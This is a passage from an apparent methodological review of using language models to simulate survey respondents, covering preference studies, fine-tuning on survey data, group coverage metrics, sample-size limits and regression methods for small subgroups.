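If the real person likes country and classic rock and the simulated one likes those two plus folk and gospel, the two sets share two of four genres, so the distance between them is 0.5. Other things equal, the distance was 0.02 higher for White respondents, 0.01 higher for each additional year of schooling, and about 0.02 higher for each additional $10,000 of income. It was 0.03 higher for women, the only one of these differences in the expected direction.

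This is weak evidence that models simulate minorities' tastes better. All the characteristics together explained only 6 percent of the variation in distance, and the result for race depends on the list of genres. On popular genres, the distance was 0.06 lower for White respondents. On the others it was 0.09 higher, probably because the models gave White people so much folk and bluegrass. A survey with more chart music and less folk could have reversed the overall result. But the finding does show that a shortage of training data for minorities can't explain why simulated people like too much music.

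The survey was more than a decade old when the three models came out in early 2025, and those models are now well behind the best ones. Ma and colleagues also used only one style of prompt, which gave demographic facts but nothing about a person's habits or other tastes. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), a follow-up on opinions, suggests that the problem with links persists in a newer model. GPT-5.4 answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics as 2,012 Singaporeans. The correlation between simulated and real links was 0.28 for immigration and 0.57 for ethics when the model answered in small blocks of questions, and 0.42 and 0.69 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once. Resamples of the real respondents scored at least 0.998. The model's correlations are much higher than 0.06, but the improvement could be due to the change of subject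 rather than the newer model.

### Books

Reading preferences give some independent evidence that models overstate how much people like things. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed 346 people summaries from a set of 235 books that *The New York Times* had selected as the best of recent decades. Each person rated 26 of the books on a four-point scale for how likely they were to read them. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then predicted the ratings of Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

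Naming the group helped much less with books than with opinions. On Pew opinion questions, the lowest total variation distance of any model fell from 0.372 without a group to 0.181 with one. On books, it rose from 0.210 to 0.226. Meister and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer when a question touches on values only indirectly.

The book data support that conclusion only weakly, though. Each group's distribution for a book comes from about 18 ratings. By a rough calculation, even a perfect simulator would have an error of about 0.16 on a sample that small, so a group label could do little to reduce an error of 0.21.

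Combining all the books removes most of this noise and shows that the models overstated Democrats' interest in reading them. Simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real ones, and "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent. People who guessed how Democrats would answer made the same error to a smaller degree. Showing the models how the group had rated five similar books greatly reduced the error, but this requires already having some of the group's ratings.

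### Products

Companies want simulated consumers mainly to predict which products will sell, and the results for this use are more favorable. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated their intention to buy new personal care products from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o gave a number directly, it nearly always chose 3, while real people mostly chose 4 or 5, so models don't overstate liking under every method.

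The researchers had the model write a short statement of its intention instead. A second program converted the statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the statement with five reference statements, one for each rating. The more similar a reference statement was, the more probability its rating received. This raised the similarity between simulated and real distributions from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The products' average simulated ratings correlated with the real averages 90 percent as strongly as the averages from two halves of the human sample correlated with each other.

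When Gemini 2.0 Flash was given no demographic description, the similarity of the distributions rose to 0.91, but the score for ranking products fell from 92 to 50 percent. Real ratings averaged about 4.0 for almost every product, so a simulator that rates every product about the same can match the distributions well without predicting which products people prefer. Maier and colleagues have a commercial interest in the method because they work for the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and for PyMC Labs. They tested one product at a time, so their results don't show whether each simulated shopper would like a plausible combination of products.

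Models can predict one kind of answer well and another badly, even for the same product. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a 2010 experiment in which Koreans shopped for instant noodles under 12 promotions. The data had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. The best model's brand choices correlated at 0.96 with the real ones across promotions, perhaps because each prompt named the brand on offer. The number of packs was much harder to predict. A baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the overall human distribution had an average error (Wasserstein distance) of 0.64 packs, while the best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 1.47. The baseline has the advantage of using real answers, but some models that predicted average quantities well still had worse distributions than it did.

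A model can keep giving the same answer and still be wrong, so consistency can't stand in for missing sales or survey data. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of nine open models' stated preferences among 300 airports as travel destinations and among restaurants and consumer products. Each model's top choices settled after a few repetitions, but different models settled on different choices. Even Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, and switching between them changed the answers more than rewriting the prompt did. The study had no human answers to compare with, but models that disagree this much can't all be right.

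## Questions that no survey has asked

Nobody can score a forecast for a question that people have never answered. To test simulators on new questions, researchers instead take questions that people have answered and withhold the answers. They can withhold all the answers to a question or only some, and they can do the same with a group's answers, which gives four cases:

| | Known question (the simulator has some people's answers to it) | New question (it has nobody's) |
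|---|---|---|
| Known group (the simulator has its answers to other questions) | People over 65 on infant implants, after a national poll on the subject | People over 65 on a hearing device that went on sale last week |
| New group (it has none of its answers) | Deaf parents on infant implants, after a poll that didn't record who was deaf | Deaf parents on the new device |

When a survey has already asked a question, the public's overall answer is a good forecast for most groups. Robbani's test combined known questions with new groups. For groups defined by age and party, the average of the other groups' answers was far more accurate than the language model. No such average exists for a new question, and if the group is also new, there is no record of how its members usually differ from other people.

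### Questions with a known national result

In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight language model on more than 12 million published answer distributions. Each distribution shows how a group, such as women or people with a degree, answered a question, and together they cover over 10,000 questions and about 40 European countries. The model takes a question, a group and a reference distribution, normally the whole country's answer to the same question, and predicts how the group's answers differ from that reference.

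Suppose 60 percent of a country favors banning cars from city centers, and women said yes 3 points more often than the whole country on earlier yes-or-no questions. A simple statistical model would predict 63 percent for women and add the same 3 points on a question about hunting. A language model can take the question's subject into account, so it might add 8 points for the car ban and subtract 10 for hunting. Before training began, Imam chose a statistical model of this kind as the main comparison.

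These are the average total variation distances from the real answers on two sets of test data:

| Forecast | 278 questions with new wording | Results collected after the base model's release |
|---|---|---|
| National result | 0.0556 | 0.0506 |
| National result plus the group's last published gap | 0.0554 | 0.0405 |
| Statistical model | 0.0509 | 0.0496 |
| Imam's model | 0.0449 | 0.0458 |

On the 278 questions, the language model's error was 12 percent lower than the statistical model's and 19 percent lower than the national result's. The improvement is small in absolute terms because the groups' answers were close to the national results.

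The last column shows how repeated questions can make a method look better than it is. About 85 percent of the data in that column comes from questions asked in earlier rounds of the same surveys. Copying each group's last published gap cut the error on this data by 20 percent and beat the trained model. On questions with new wording, copying cut the error by less than 1 percent, presumably because there was rarely an earlier gap to copy. A language model that had memorized old survey results would have a similar advantage on repeated questions and lose it on new ones.

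Imam also gave the same input to two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Training on millions of survey results let the much smaller specialized model roughly match their accuracy on familiar opinion surveys. But on a sample of questions with new wording, its error was 0.0468, compared with 0.0369 for Opus 5 and 0.0331 for Opus 5.5.

The specialized model also did worse than the national result on unfamiliar kinds of surveys. On a migration study, its error was 0.0508, compared with 0.0422 for the national result. It was also less accurate on a social attitudes survey, a transit operator's passenger survey and a set of travel surveys, although the difference on the travel surveys could be chance. To limit these errors, Imam added a rule that returns the reference unless a signal in the model's output passes a threshold. In a test with an earlier version, the rule used the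 model's adjustments for only 2 percent of the transit results and avoided most of the loss in accuracy. But setting the threshold requires real answers to other questions in the same survey, which a user with an entirely new survey doesn't have.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried to predict a model's errors on a new survey without collecting any answers to it. They compared GPT-4o-mini's predictions with real answers to 84 policy questions from 20 groups defined by ideology, gender and race. They then fitted a formula that predicts the error from the group and the question's content, and tested it on questions they had left out of the fitting. Errors were more predictable when the model stated a distribution of answers directly than when it answered as one person at a time. All the questions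 concerned American policy, so the formula may not work for a question about a medical device.

None of Imam's scored questions was new in the sense of the first table, because the model always received a real overall answer. The closest the paper comes to an unasked question is a simulation of a planned metro closure. A conventional formula predicts that 9.3 percent of affected riders would change their behavior. Given that figure as a reference, the model predicted 11.8 percent. Without a reference, it predicted 45 percent, and the length of the delay hardly affected its answer, though riders surely care whether a detour takes five minutes or forty. The closure hasn't happened, so nobody knows which figure is closest. Imam, who founded the company that sells the model, doesn't name the training sources, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly.

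### Predicting one person's answers from others

Another way to predict a person's answer to a new question is to use their answers to related ones. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's elections in January 2024. For each respondent, a language model received five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, and predicted the answers to 14 others. The researchers made sure that each of the 14 had a related question among the 28. For example, the model was given how much someone liked two of the parties before predicting how much they liked a third.

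| Method | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

The two statistical methods learned from about 960 other respondents' answers to the target questions, while the language models worked zero-shot, without seeing any such answers. Ku and colleagues therefore consider 52 percent a good result, only 6 points below the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

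However, the prompt also contained the population's distribution of answers to each target question. The models could have scored 46.6 percent by always picking the most common answer, so information about each person added at most 5.5 points. Someone with a new question would have no distribution to put in the prompt. The results for the statistical methods are more encouraging for anyone who can collect some data first. Using demographics alone improved on always picking the most common answer by only 0.4 points, while using demographics and the 28 answers together improved on it by 11.7.

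Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. The language models averaged 67 percent on which party would best improve welfare, slightly above the random forest. They averaged 23 percent, compared with the random forest's 56 percent, on a question that used a scale from 0 to 10 for whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification with China. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models hedge on this sensitive subject, but their test gives this little support. Removing the safety training raised Gemma's score on the question from 12.0 to 18.5 percent but lowered gpt-oss's score from 28.2 to 18.6 percent. Two of the models spread people more widely along the scale than the real answers did, even though the prompt included the overall distribution.

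### Questions with no known answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave their models no answers to the test questions. The training part of their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 Pew questions and about 70,000 distributions of answers from 22 American groups. They fine-tuned four base models to predict each distribution from the question and the group's label. As in pre-training, they minimized the KL divergence, but the target distribution came from a survey of the group instead of from text people happened to write.

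The researchers then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other survey rounds and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for the largest model:

| Forecast | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B with the best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B after fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
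| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed 41 percent of the gap between the prompted model and real respondents on the Pew questions and 50 percent on the General Social Survey. These results are much stronger evidence about new questions than a test on repeated ones. Because a different organization runs the General Social Survey, the improvement there also shows that the models learned more than Pew's style.

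More data of the same kind would reduce the error slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from training on all of it. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the error of Mistral 7B from 0.096 to 0.07, or about 13 percent for each quadrupling. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the fourfold range of data they tested, and surveys with the 80,000 different questions it would require may not exist.

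A question can have new wording but still closely resemble questions in the training data. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a random 70 percent of a set of Pew questions. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on the questions left out, almost as low as the 0.12 on those used for training. But with a random split, most of the questions left out have similar questions on the same topic in the training set. Jo also tested transfer between topics and found that it depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. Training on political surveys may therefore do little for a question about hearing devices.

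*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on the results of international surveys. This worked better than prompting on new countries and new questions, but even the best models struggled, especially with the new questions. The benefit also depends on the model. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which developed a competing method, applied this fine-tuning to four models and tested them on new questions. Fine-tuning reduced the error of Mistral 7B from 0.327 to 0.217 but raised that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.394 to 0.539, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match.

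Fine-tuning can also make the answers less varied. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* tested models on six questions left out of the training data. The most accurate model, fine-tuned on other questions from the same survey, matched 57.9 percent of individual answers but kept only half of their spread. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6 percent, with no spread. An ordinary base model matched 50.3 percent, but its answer distributions were slightly closer to the real ones than the most accurate model's.

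*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result for four small models and three surveys. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical variety of answers was within 10 percent of the human level in all twelve combinations of model and survey. The training method probably explains much of the difference. These models learned to imitate real respondents' answers, while the most accurate model in the other study learned to prefer one answer over another. When the researcher in that other study trained the same small model both ways, imitation reduced the spread of answers less than preference training did.

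### New groups on new questions

Suh and colleagues also tested the hardest of the four cases. The SubPOP training data contain no results by age, so they used a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to predict how four age groups would answer new questions. For these age groups, fine-tuning closed an average of 44.7 percent of the gap between the prompted model and real respondents, compared with 46.7 percent for the groups in the training data.

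That result alone doesn't show that the model can represent a new group. Most of the improvement could come from better predictions of what Americans in general think, which would help with any large American group. Suh and colleagues therefore tested the model with prompts that named the wrong group. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The fine-tuned model's predictions for a group likewise got worse the further the education level in the prompt was from the correct one. The original model did not show this pattern.

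Of the six education groups, the training data included only people without a high-school diploma and college graduates. Three of the other four lie between those two, so the model could estimate their answers by interpolation. Deaf parents don't lie between two groups in the data, and a feature such as deafness can change an opinion in a direction that no other group's answers show. Suh and colleagues leave open whether their method works for combinations of features.

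### Answers in people's own words

All these experiments used questions with fixed options, but a user may ask an open-ended question. A deaf parent might say that the choice of an implant depends on whether the child also learns to sign. That answer doesn't fit on a scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and a simulator could predict ratings on that scale perfectly without ever producing such an answer.

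Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that researchers should let simulated people answer freely. They found that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it. Their argument draws on research with human respondents, where open questions uncover views the researcher didn't expect and avoid pushing people toward ready-made categories. They add that a written answer shows how the respondent understood the question, so simulated answers can help test a questionnaire before real people see it.

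This last use seems sound, since the researcher can judge for herself whether a simulated misunderstanding is plausible. The argument about unexpected views is weaker. When a model gives a surprising answer, the researcher can't tell from the text alone whether the view is common, rare or invented, whereas a real person's answer shows that at least one person holds it.

Free text also doesn't guarantee variety. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-written answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical AI answer mentioned four themes, as a helpful assistant would, while the typical person named only the one thing they cared about. The AI answers were still more alike than the human ones. Nearly 30 percent of the people wanted their data deleted, compared with 11 percent of the AI answers.

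Open answers are also harder to score. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, whose producers ask 100 people each question. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Jo generated 100 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and compared each group's share with the human share. On about 30 percent of the questions, none of the original model's answers matched any that people had given. Fine-tuning reduced this to 20 percent on new questions, but the average total variation distance was still 0.67. The model was very small, and some of the misses may come from imperfect grouping. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this kind of error because they give the model the possible answers.

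Models can underrepresent unusual views even when given those views to summarize. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarize what thousands of Americans had written about public issues. The researchers trained a separate program on people's ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion. For each of two questions, they collected 1,000 opinions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most people's. The summaries scored lower for writers who said it did, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives.

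The researchers then used a second method to identify minorities, looking for opinions whose meaning was unusual, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Fewer than 10 percent of the people identified by either method were identified by both, yet the models represented both groups less well. The gap for randomly chosen sets of opinions was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

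Some gap is probably unavoidable in a short summary, because leaving out a rare view affects fewer people than leaving out a common one. The scoring program is also imperfect, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. Summarizing real opinions also differs from simulating people, but it is easier in this respect, because the models only had to keep minority views they had read, while a simulator has to produce those views without having read them.

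### Choosing the groups for a new question

So far, the researcher or user has chosen which group to simulate. Someone with a new question may instead want to know which groups are likely to disagree about it. *Demographic Pluralism* estimates how a whole country would answer, and it chooses the groups automatically. It always divides people by age and gender, and uses a language model to select whichever of education, religion and ethnicity also matter for the question.

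For a question to Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, the language model chose education and religion. The system then formed every combination of features, such as Christian women aged 15 to 64 with a university education, and estimated the size of each group by multiplying the published shares for its features. The language model removed combinations it rated as unlikely to exist in Belgium. For each remaining group, it generated a typical person and up to three opinions that person might hold. The system predicted a distribution of answers for each opinion and averaged the results, first within groups and then across them.

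The system doesn't use survey answers at any step, so it can handle a new question. An older method combines models trained on different communities' writing. The system's error was 8 to 26 percent lower than that method's on 2,088 questions from surveys in 131 countries and on a smaller set about health and the environment.

Choosing the features for each question seemed to matter most for the health and environment questions. On those, using all five features every time raised the error of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.255 to 0.353, compared with a rise from 0.268 to 0.280 on the full collection. But it isn't clear that irrelevant features caused the increase. In a separate comparison limited to cases with data on every feature, Wu and colleagues found that using all five did as well as any smaller set.

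Weighting every group equally also made the national forecasts slightly more accurate than weighting groups by their estimated size. Weighting by size would give exactly the right total if the predictions for each group and the sizes were correct. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups, which helps explain why ignoring size improved the result. Here too, a good national forecast is weak evidence that the predictions for individual groups are accurate.

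The choice of features fails completely when the relevant one isn't on the list. For a question about cochlear implants, the model can choose education, religion and ethnicity, but the instructions don't let it choose deafness or parenthood. Suppose, as in the invented poll in the first section, that 80 percent of hearing parents and 30 percent of deaf parents favor implants. If 3.8 in 1,000 parents in every group are deaf, the true figure for parents in each group is

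0.9962 × 80 + 0.0038 × 30 ≈ 79.8 percent.

The system could correctly predict 79.8 percent for parents of every age, religion and level of education without showing that deaf parents differ from the rest by 50 points. Dividing parents more finely by the same features wouldn't reveal this difference, and neither would a better language model, as long as it has to choose from the same list.

Even if deafness were added to the list, the next step could remove the group. The Belgian example includes Muslims with a secondary education or less, but none who have a university education or are over 65. By the system's estimates, university-educated Muslims aged 15 to 64 make up about 2 percent of the population covered. The language model must have classified them as unlikely to exist, although it kept another, far smaller group. Across the collection, this step removed nearly half of the combinations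 the published shares allowed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can exclude real minorities.

A system could let the model propose any feature. This would probably work for the question about implants, because it mentions deafness. It would be less reliable for a question about banks that close their branches and serve customers by phone, where deafness matters but nothing in the wording suggests it. The system would also need the size of each proposed group. Governments publish figures on age and education, but rarely on how many parents are deaf, so the model would often have to guess both what a group thinks and how many people belong to it.

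## Counting groups and measuring how many are covered

Simple arithmetic shows why no tester can check every group in advance. Suppose a survey records k attributes, such as age or religion, and each has m possible values. The description of a group either fixes an attribute at one of its m values or leaves it open, which makes m + 1 choices per attribute. One description leaves every attribute open and so covers the whole population. The number of groups is therefore

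(m + 1)ᵏ − 1

With ten attributes of four values each, this comes to 5¹⁰ − 1, or 9,765,624. Of these groups, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 fix all ten attributes. A survey of 10,000 people averages about 0.01 respondents for each of these fully specified cells, and at least 99 percent of the cells are empty. Groups with fewer fixed attributes are larger, but there are far fewer of them:

| Attributes fixed | Number of groups | Average respondents per group |
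|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 720 | 625 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 156 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 39 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

A tester who wants at least 30 respondents per group can typically fix up to four attributes. That gives 62,200 groups, or 0.6 percent of the total.

The Pew surveys show the same problem with fewer attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used seven attributes with two to six values each, which allow 105,839 groups. They examined the 1,791 groups, or 1.7 percent, that had up to three features and at least 20 respondents.

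People also define groups with "or", as in "divorced or widowed". If a description can allow any set of values for each attribute, the ten attributes define about 577 billion groups.

The list of attributes has no natural end either. Adding deafness as an eleventh attribute, with the values yes and no, triples the first count to about 29 million, and adding parenthood triples it again. However long the list is, a user can name a feature that isn't on it, such as owning a hearing device that went on sale after the survey.

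There are millions of groups, too many to test one at a time, but a simulator doesn't have to treat each one as a separate problem. In the Pew data, the effects of separate features mostly added up, so a simulator that got the single features right and added them correctly would be roughly right about many groups that nobody had checked. The hard part is finding the groups for which adding the effects gives the wrong answer.

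### Average error, worst-group error and group coverage

Any summary of accuracy across groups depends on which groups and questions the tester includes. Let e(g, q) be the distance between the simulated and real answers of group g to question q. For a stated family of groups and a stated set of questions, a tester can report:

- average error, the mean of e(g, q) over all the groups and questions;
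- worst-group error, the largest error of any group, after averaging each group's errors over the questions;
- group coverage, the share of groups whose average error is no more than a stated limit.

These measures can rank simulators differently, as in this invented example with 100 groups and a limit of 5 percentage points:

| | Errors | Average error | Worst-group error | Group coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
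| Simulator E | 2 points in 99 groups, 40 in one | 2.4 | 40 | 99% |
| Simulator F | 6 points in every group | 6.0 | 6 | 0% |
| Simulator G | 1 point in 70 groups, 12 in 30 | 4.3 | 12 | 70% |

Simulator E has the best average and the best coverage, but it is useless to someone asking about the one group it gets wrong. Simulator F has the smallest error on its worst group. Its coverage is 0 percent with a limit of 5 points and 100 percent with a limit of 6, so a tester should report coverage at several limits.

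Averaging over questions can hide a failure too. If a simulator is off by 1 point for deaf parents on 99 questions and by 40 points on one about cochlear implants, its average error for them is 1.4 points, and the group counts as covered. Counting each pair of group and question separately would expose the failure, but only as one pair among many.

Coverage also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the family of 9,765,624 groups, the average group has eight fixed attributes, so equal weights would make coverage depend almost entirely on groups with no respondents. Weighting groups by size avoids this, but then small groups such as deaf parents hardly affect the result. A coverage figure means little unless the tester states the family, the weights, the smallest group allowed and the questions.

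Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured how far apart these summaries can be. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 profiles of 5,141 people who had reported voting for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. Each profile stated the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The model predicted 85 percent of the votes correctly, and its total for Biden was off by only 3.1 points. These are its errors in the Democratic share for three ways of dividing the same voters:

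| Grouping | Mean group error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Gender | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Education | 4.8 | 10.9 |

Gender has the largest mean error of the three groupings, but the group with the largest error is in the race grouping. The overall estimate looked accurate partly because errors canceled. The model put men's support for Biden almost 11 points too low and women's 3.5 points too high. With an error limit of 5 points, group coverage for gender would be one group out of two.

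Qi and colleagues then changed the prompt, telling the model to consider individual factors such as ideology and to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. Accuracy rose slightly, from 84.7 to 85.0 percent, and the error in the total fell from 3.1 to 2.6 points, so a developer who looked only at these figures would have kept the new prompt. But the error for Native American voters, already the largest of any group, rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The model had overstated their support for Biden under the original prompt, and with the new prompt it overstated that support even more.

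Another way to compare groups is to divide the accuracy for one by the accuracy for another. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues used a similar measure, the Fidelity Parity Ratio, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*. They had 193 people and five open models rate 50 intersectional identity groups, to see whether the models reproduced human stereotypes. For all five models, the ratio fell below four fifths across disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status. The study tested opinions about groups, which may differ from the opinions those groups hold. A ratio also doesn't measure the level of accuracy, since a simulator that is equally inaccurate for every group has perfect parity.

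### How many respondents a test needs

The chance error in a sample shrinks slowly as the sample grows. On a yes-or-no question that splits a group evenly, the standard error of the real share is 0.5/√n with n respondents. Even a perfect simulator would then appear to have an average error of about 0.4/√n. The table also gives the apparent worst-group error of a perfect simulator across 100 separate groups of the same size, and the number of Americans a pollster would have to contact to find that many deaf people, at 3.8 per 1,000:

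| Respondents per group | Apparent average error | Apparent worst-group error | People to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 27 points | 6,600 |
| 100 | 4 points | 14 points | 26,000 |
| 400 | 2 points | 7 points | 105,000 |
| 1,600 | 1 point | 3 points | 421,000 |

With 100 respondents in each of 100 groups, even a perfect simulator would seem to be off by 14 points for some group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 10-point error for one group at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about 200 respondents from that group. Detecting a 5-point error takes about 780 respondents. Finding 200 deaf people by random sampling would mean contacting about 53,000 Americans, and finding 200 deaf parents would mean contacting many more.

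More complex measures need even larger samples. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator scored 0.85 for agreement with human data across all 1,392 respondents, where 1 is perfect. For the 215 conservatives it scored 0.40, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.65. The interval for independents ran from 0.74 to 0.91, so the simulator was almost certainly worse for conservatives, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even 215 people is more than ten times the number of deaf parents of young children in a typical large panel.

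Simulating more people doesn't help, because there are too few real respondents. In the election study, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the voters, so repeating the simulation mostly repeated its errors.

Noise also exaggerates how unequally a simulator treats groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average when testers calculate them from samples. For the variance, there is a simple correction:

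real variance between groups = expected observed variance − average sampling variance

Suppose a simulator predicts 85 percent of votes correctly in every group, and each group has 50 respondents. The observed accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 5 points from sampling alone, and subtracting the sampling variance brings the estimated spread between groups to about zero. Worst-group error has no such simple correction, because the amount by which the observed value is expected to exceed the true one depends on the number of groups, their sizes and their real errors.

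Splitting every group into subgroups can raise the worst-group error but never lower it, as long as the tester keeps all the subgroups. This holds even if the split is random. A group's signed error is the weighted average of its subgroups' signed errors, so at least one subgroup must have an error as large as the whole group's. When Qi and colleagues divided racial groups by gender, Claude's worst-group error rose from about 5 to 14 points for the 2012 election, from 7 to 18 for 2016, and from about 13 to 14 for 2020.

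To find out how much of this was noise, they shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and calculated the worst-group error each time. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the subgroups but removes any real connection with gender. The actual error was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones for 2012 and 2016 (p = 0.010 and 0.025), so the model probably had particular trouble with some combinations of race and gender. For 2020, every shuffled error was at least as large as the actual one (p = 1.00).

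The result for Native American voters also calls for caution because the group had only 89 members. The error with five runs per voter was 13.5 points, or about 12 extra votes for Biden. The 95 percent interval excluded zero, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, made nearly the same error (13.6 points). But both models simulated the same 89 people, so their agreement doesn't rule out an unusual sample. The study left out groups with fewer than 30 respondents, so the errors for those groups are unknown.

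Testers can learn more from a small group by asking many questions. For a yes-or-no question, the expected squared difference between the simulated share and the sample's share is the true squared error plus p(1 − p)/n, where p is the real share and n is the number of respondents. Even with 19 respondents, testers could subtract an estimate of p(1 − p)/n for each of 100 questions and average the results to learn whether a simulator is generally poor for deaf parents. The average could not show that the answer on implants is wrong. The same 19 people would also answer every question, so if they happened to be unusually religious, for example, that would skew many of the differences at once.

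### Borrowing data from related groups

Another way to cope with small samples is to use data from similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for AI systems in general. One of its examples is a program that predicts whether diabetes patients will soon return to the hospital. The test data had 5,000 patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Race, age and gender formed 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. Testers often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

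Structured regression starts from the usual estimate for each group a, such as the program's accuracy among its members. This estimate, Zₐ, equals the true value μₐ plus noise. The method assumes that

μₐ = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

where each φ is a feature of the group and each θ is a number to fit. Some features stand for a single attribute value, such as "Hispanic", and every Hispanic group shares them. Others stand for one complete combination, such as "Hispanic women over 80". The researchers can also include features such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. The fit minimizes

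Σ (θ₀ + θ · φ(a) − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|

where σₐ² is the sampling variance of Zₐ, so small groups count for less. The last term, the lasso penalty, makes it costly to give any feature an effect. With λ at zero, the method returns each group's own noisy estimate. With a very large λ, it gives every group the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by repeatedly fitting the formula to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth.

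The result is a compromise between variance and bias. On the diabetes data, it was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

Two older methods that pull each group's estimate toward the overall average did about as well. The formula for one of them, empirical Bayes, shows where the accuracy comes from and when it disappears:

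estimate = m + (Z − m) × τ² / (τ² + σₐ²)

Here m is the average over groups and τ² is the real variance between them. For example, a simulator's signed errors might average zero and typically vary by 5 points between groups. It overstates deaf parents' support for implants by 20 points, and a survey of 25 deaf parents, with a standard error of about 10 points, happens to measure this error exactly. The formula multiplies the 20 points by 5² / (5² + 10²), or 0.2, and estimates an error of only 4 points. With 400 deaf parents, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the estimate 16. The method is more accurate over all groups because most large errors in small samples are noise, but when such an error is real, the estimate leaves out most of it.

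Structured regression can avoid this if people who share an attribute also share the error. If the simulator overstated support by 20 points among all deaf people, other deaf respondents would reveal the error for deaf parents. But in the earlier invented example, a simulator that adds the separate effects of deafness and parenthood overstates support by 20 points for deaf parents and understates it by 20 for other deaf people. Half of deaf people in the example are parents, so the errors cancel and the simulator is right about deaf people as a whole. It is also almost exactly right about parents, and the regression would use both results as evidence that the simulator is accurate for deaf parents.

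Such reversals seem to be rare in real American opinions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos take this as support for multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard polling method that estimates a small group's answers from those of related groups. Simulators' errors are less regular, because language models tend to neglect one of two features. It may be safer, then, to apply the regression to real people's answers and then compare the simulator's answers with the resulting estimates.

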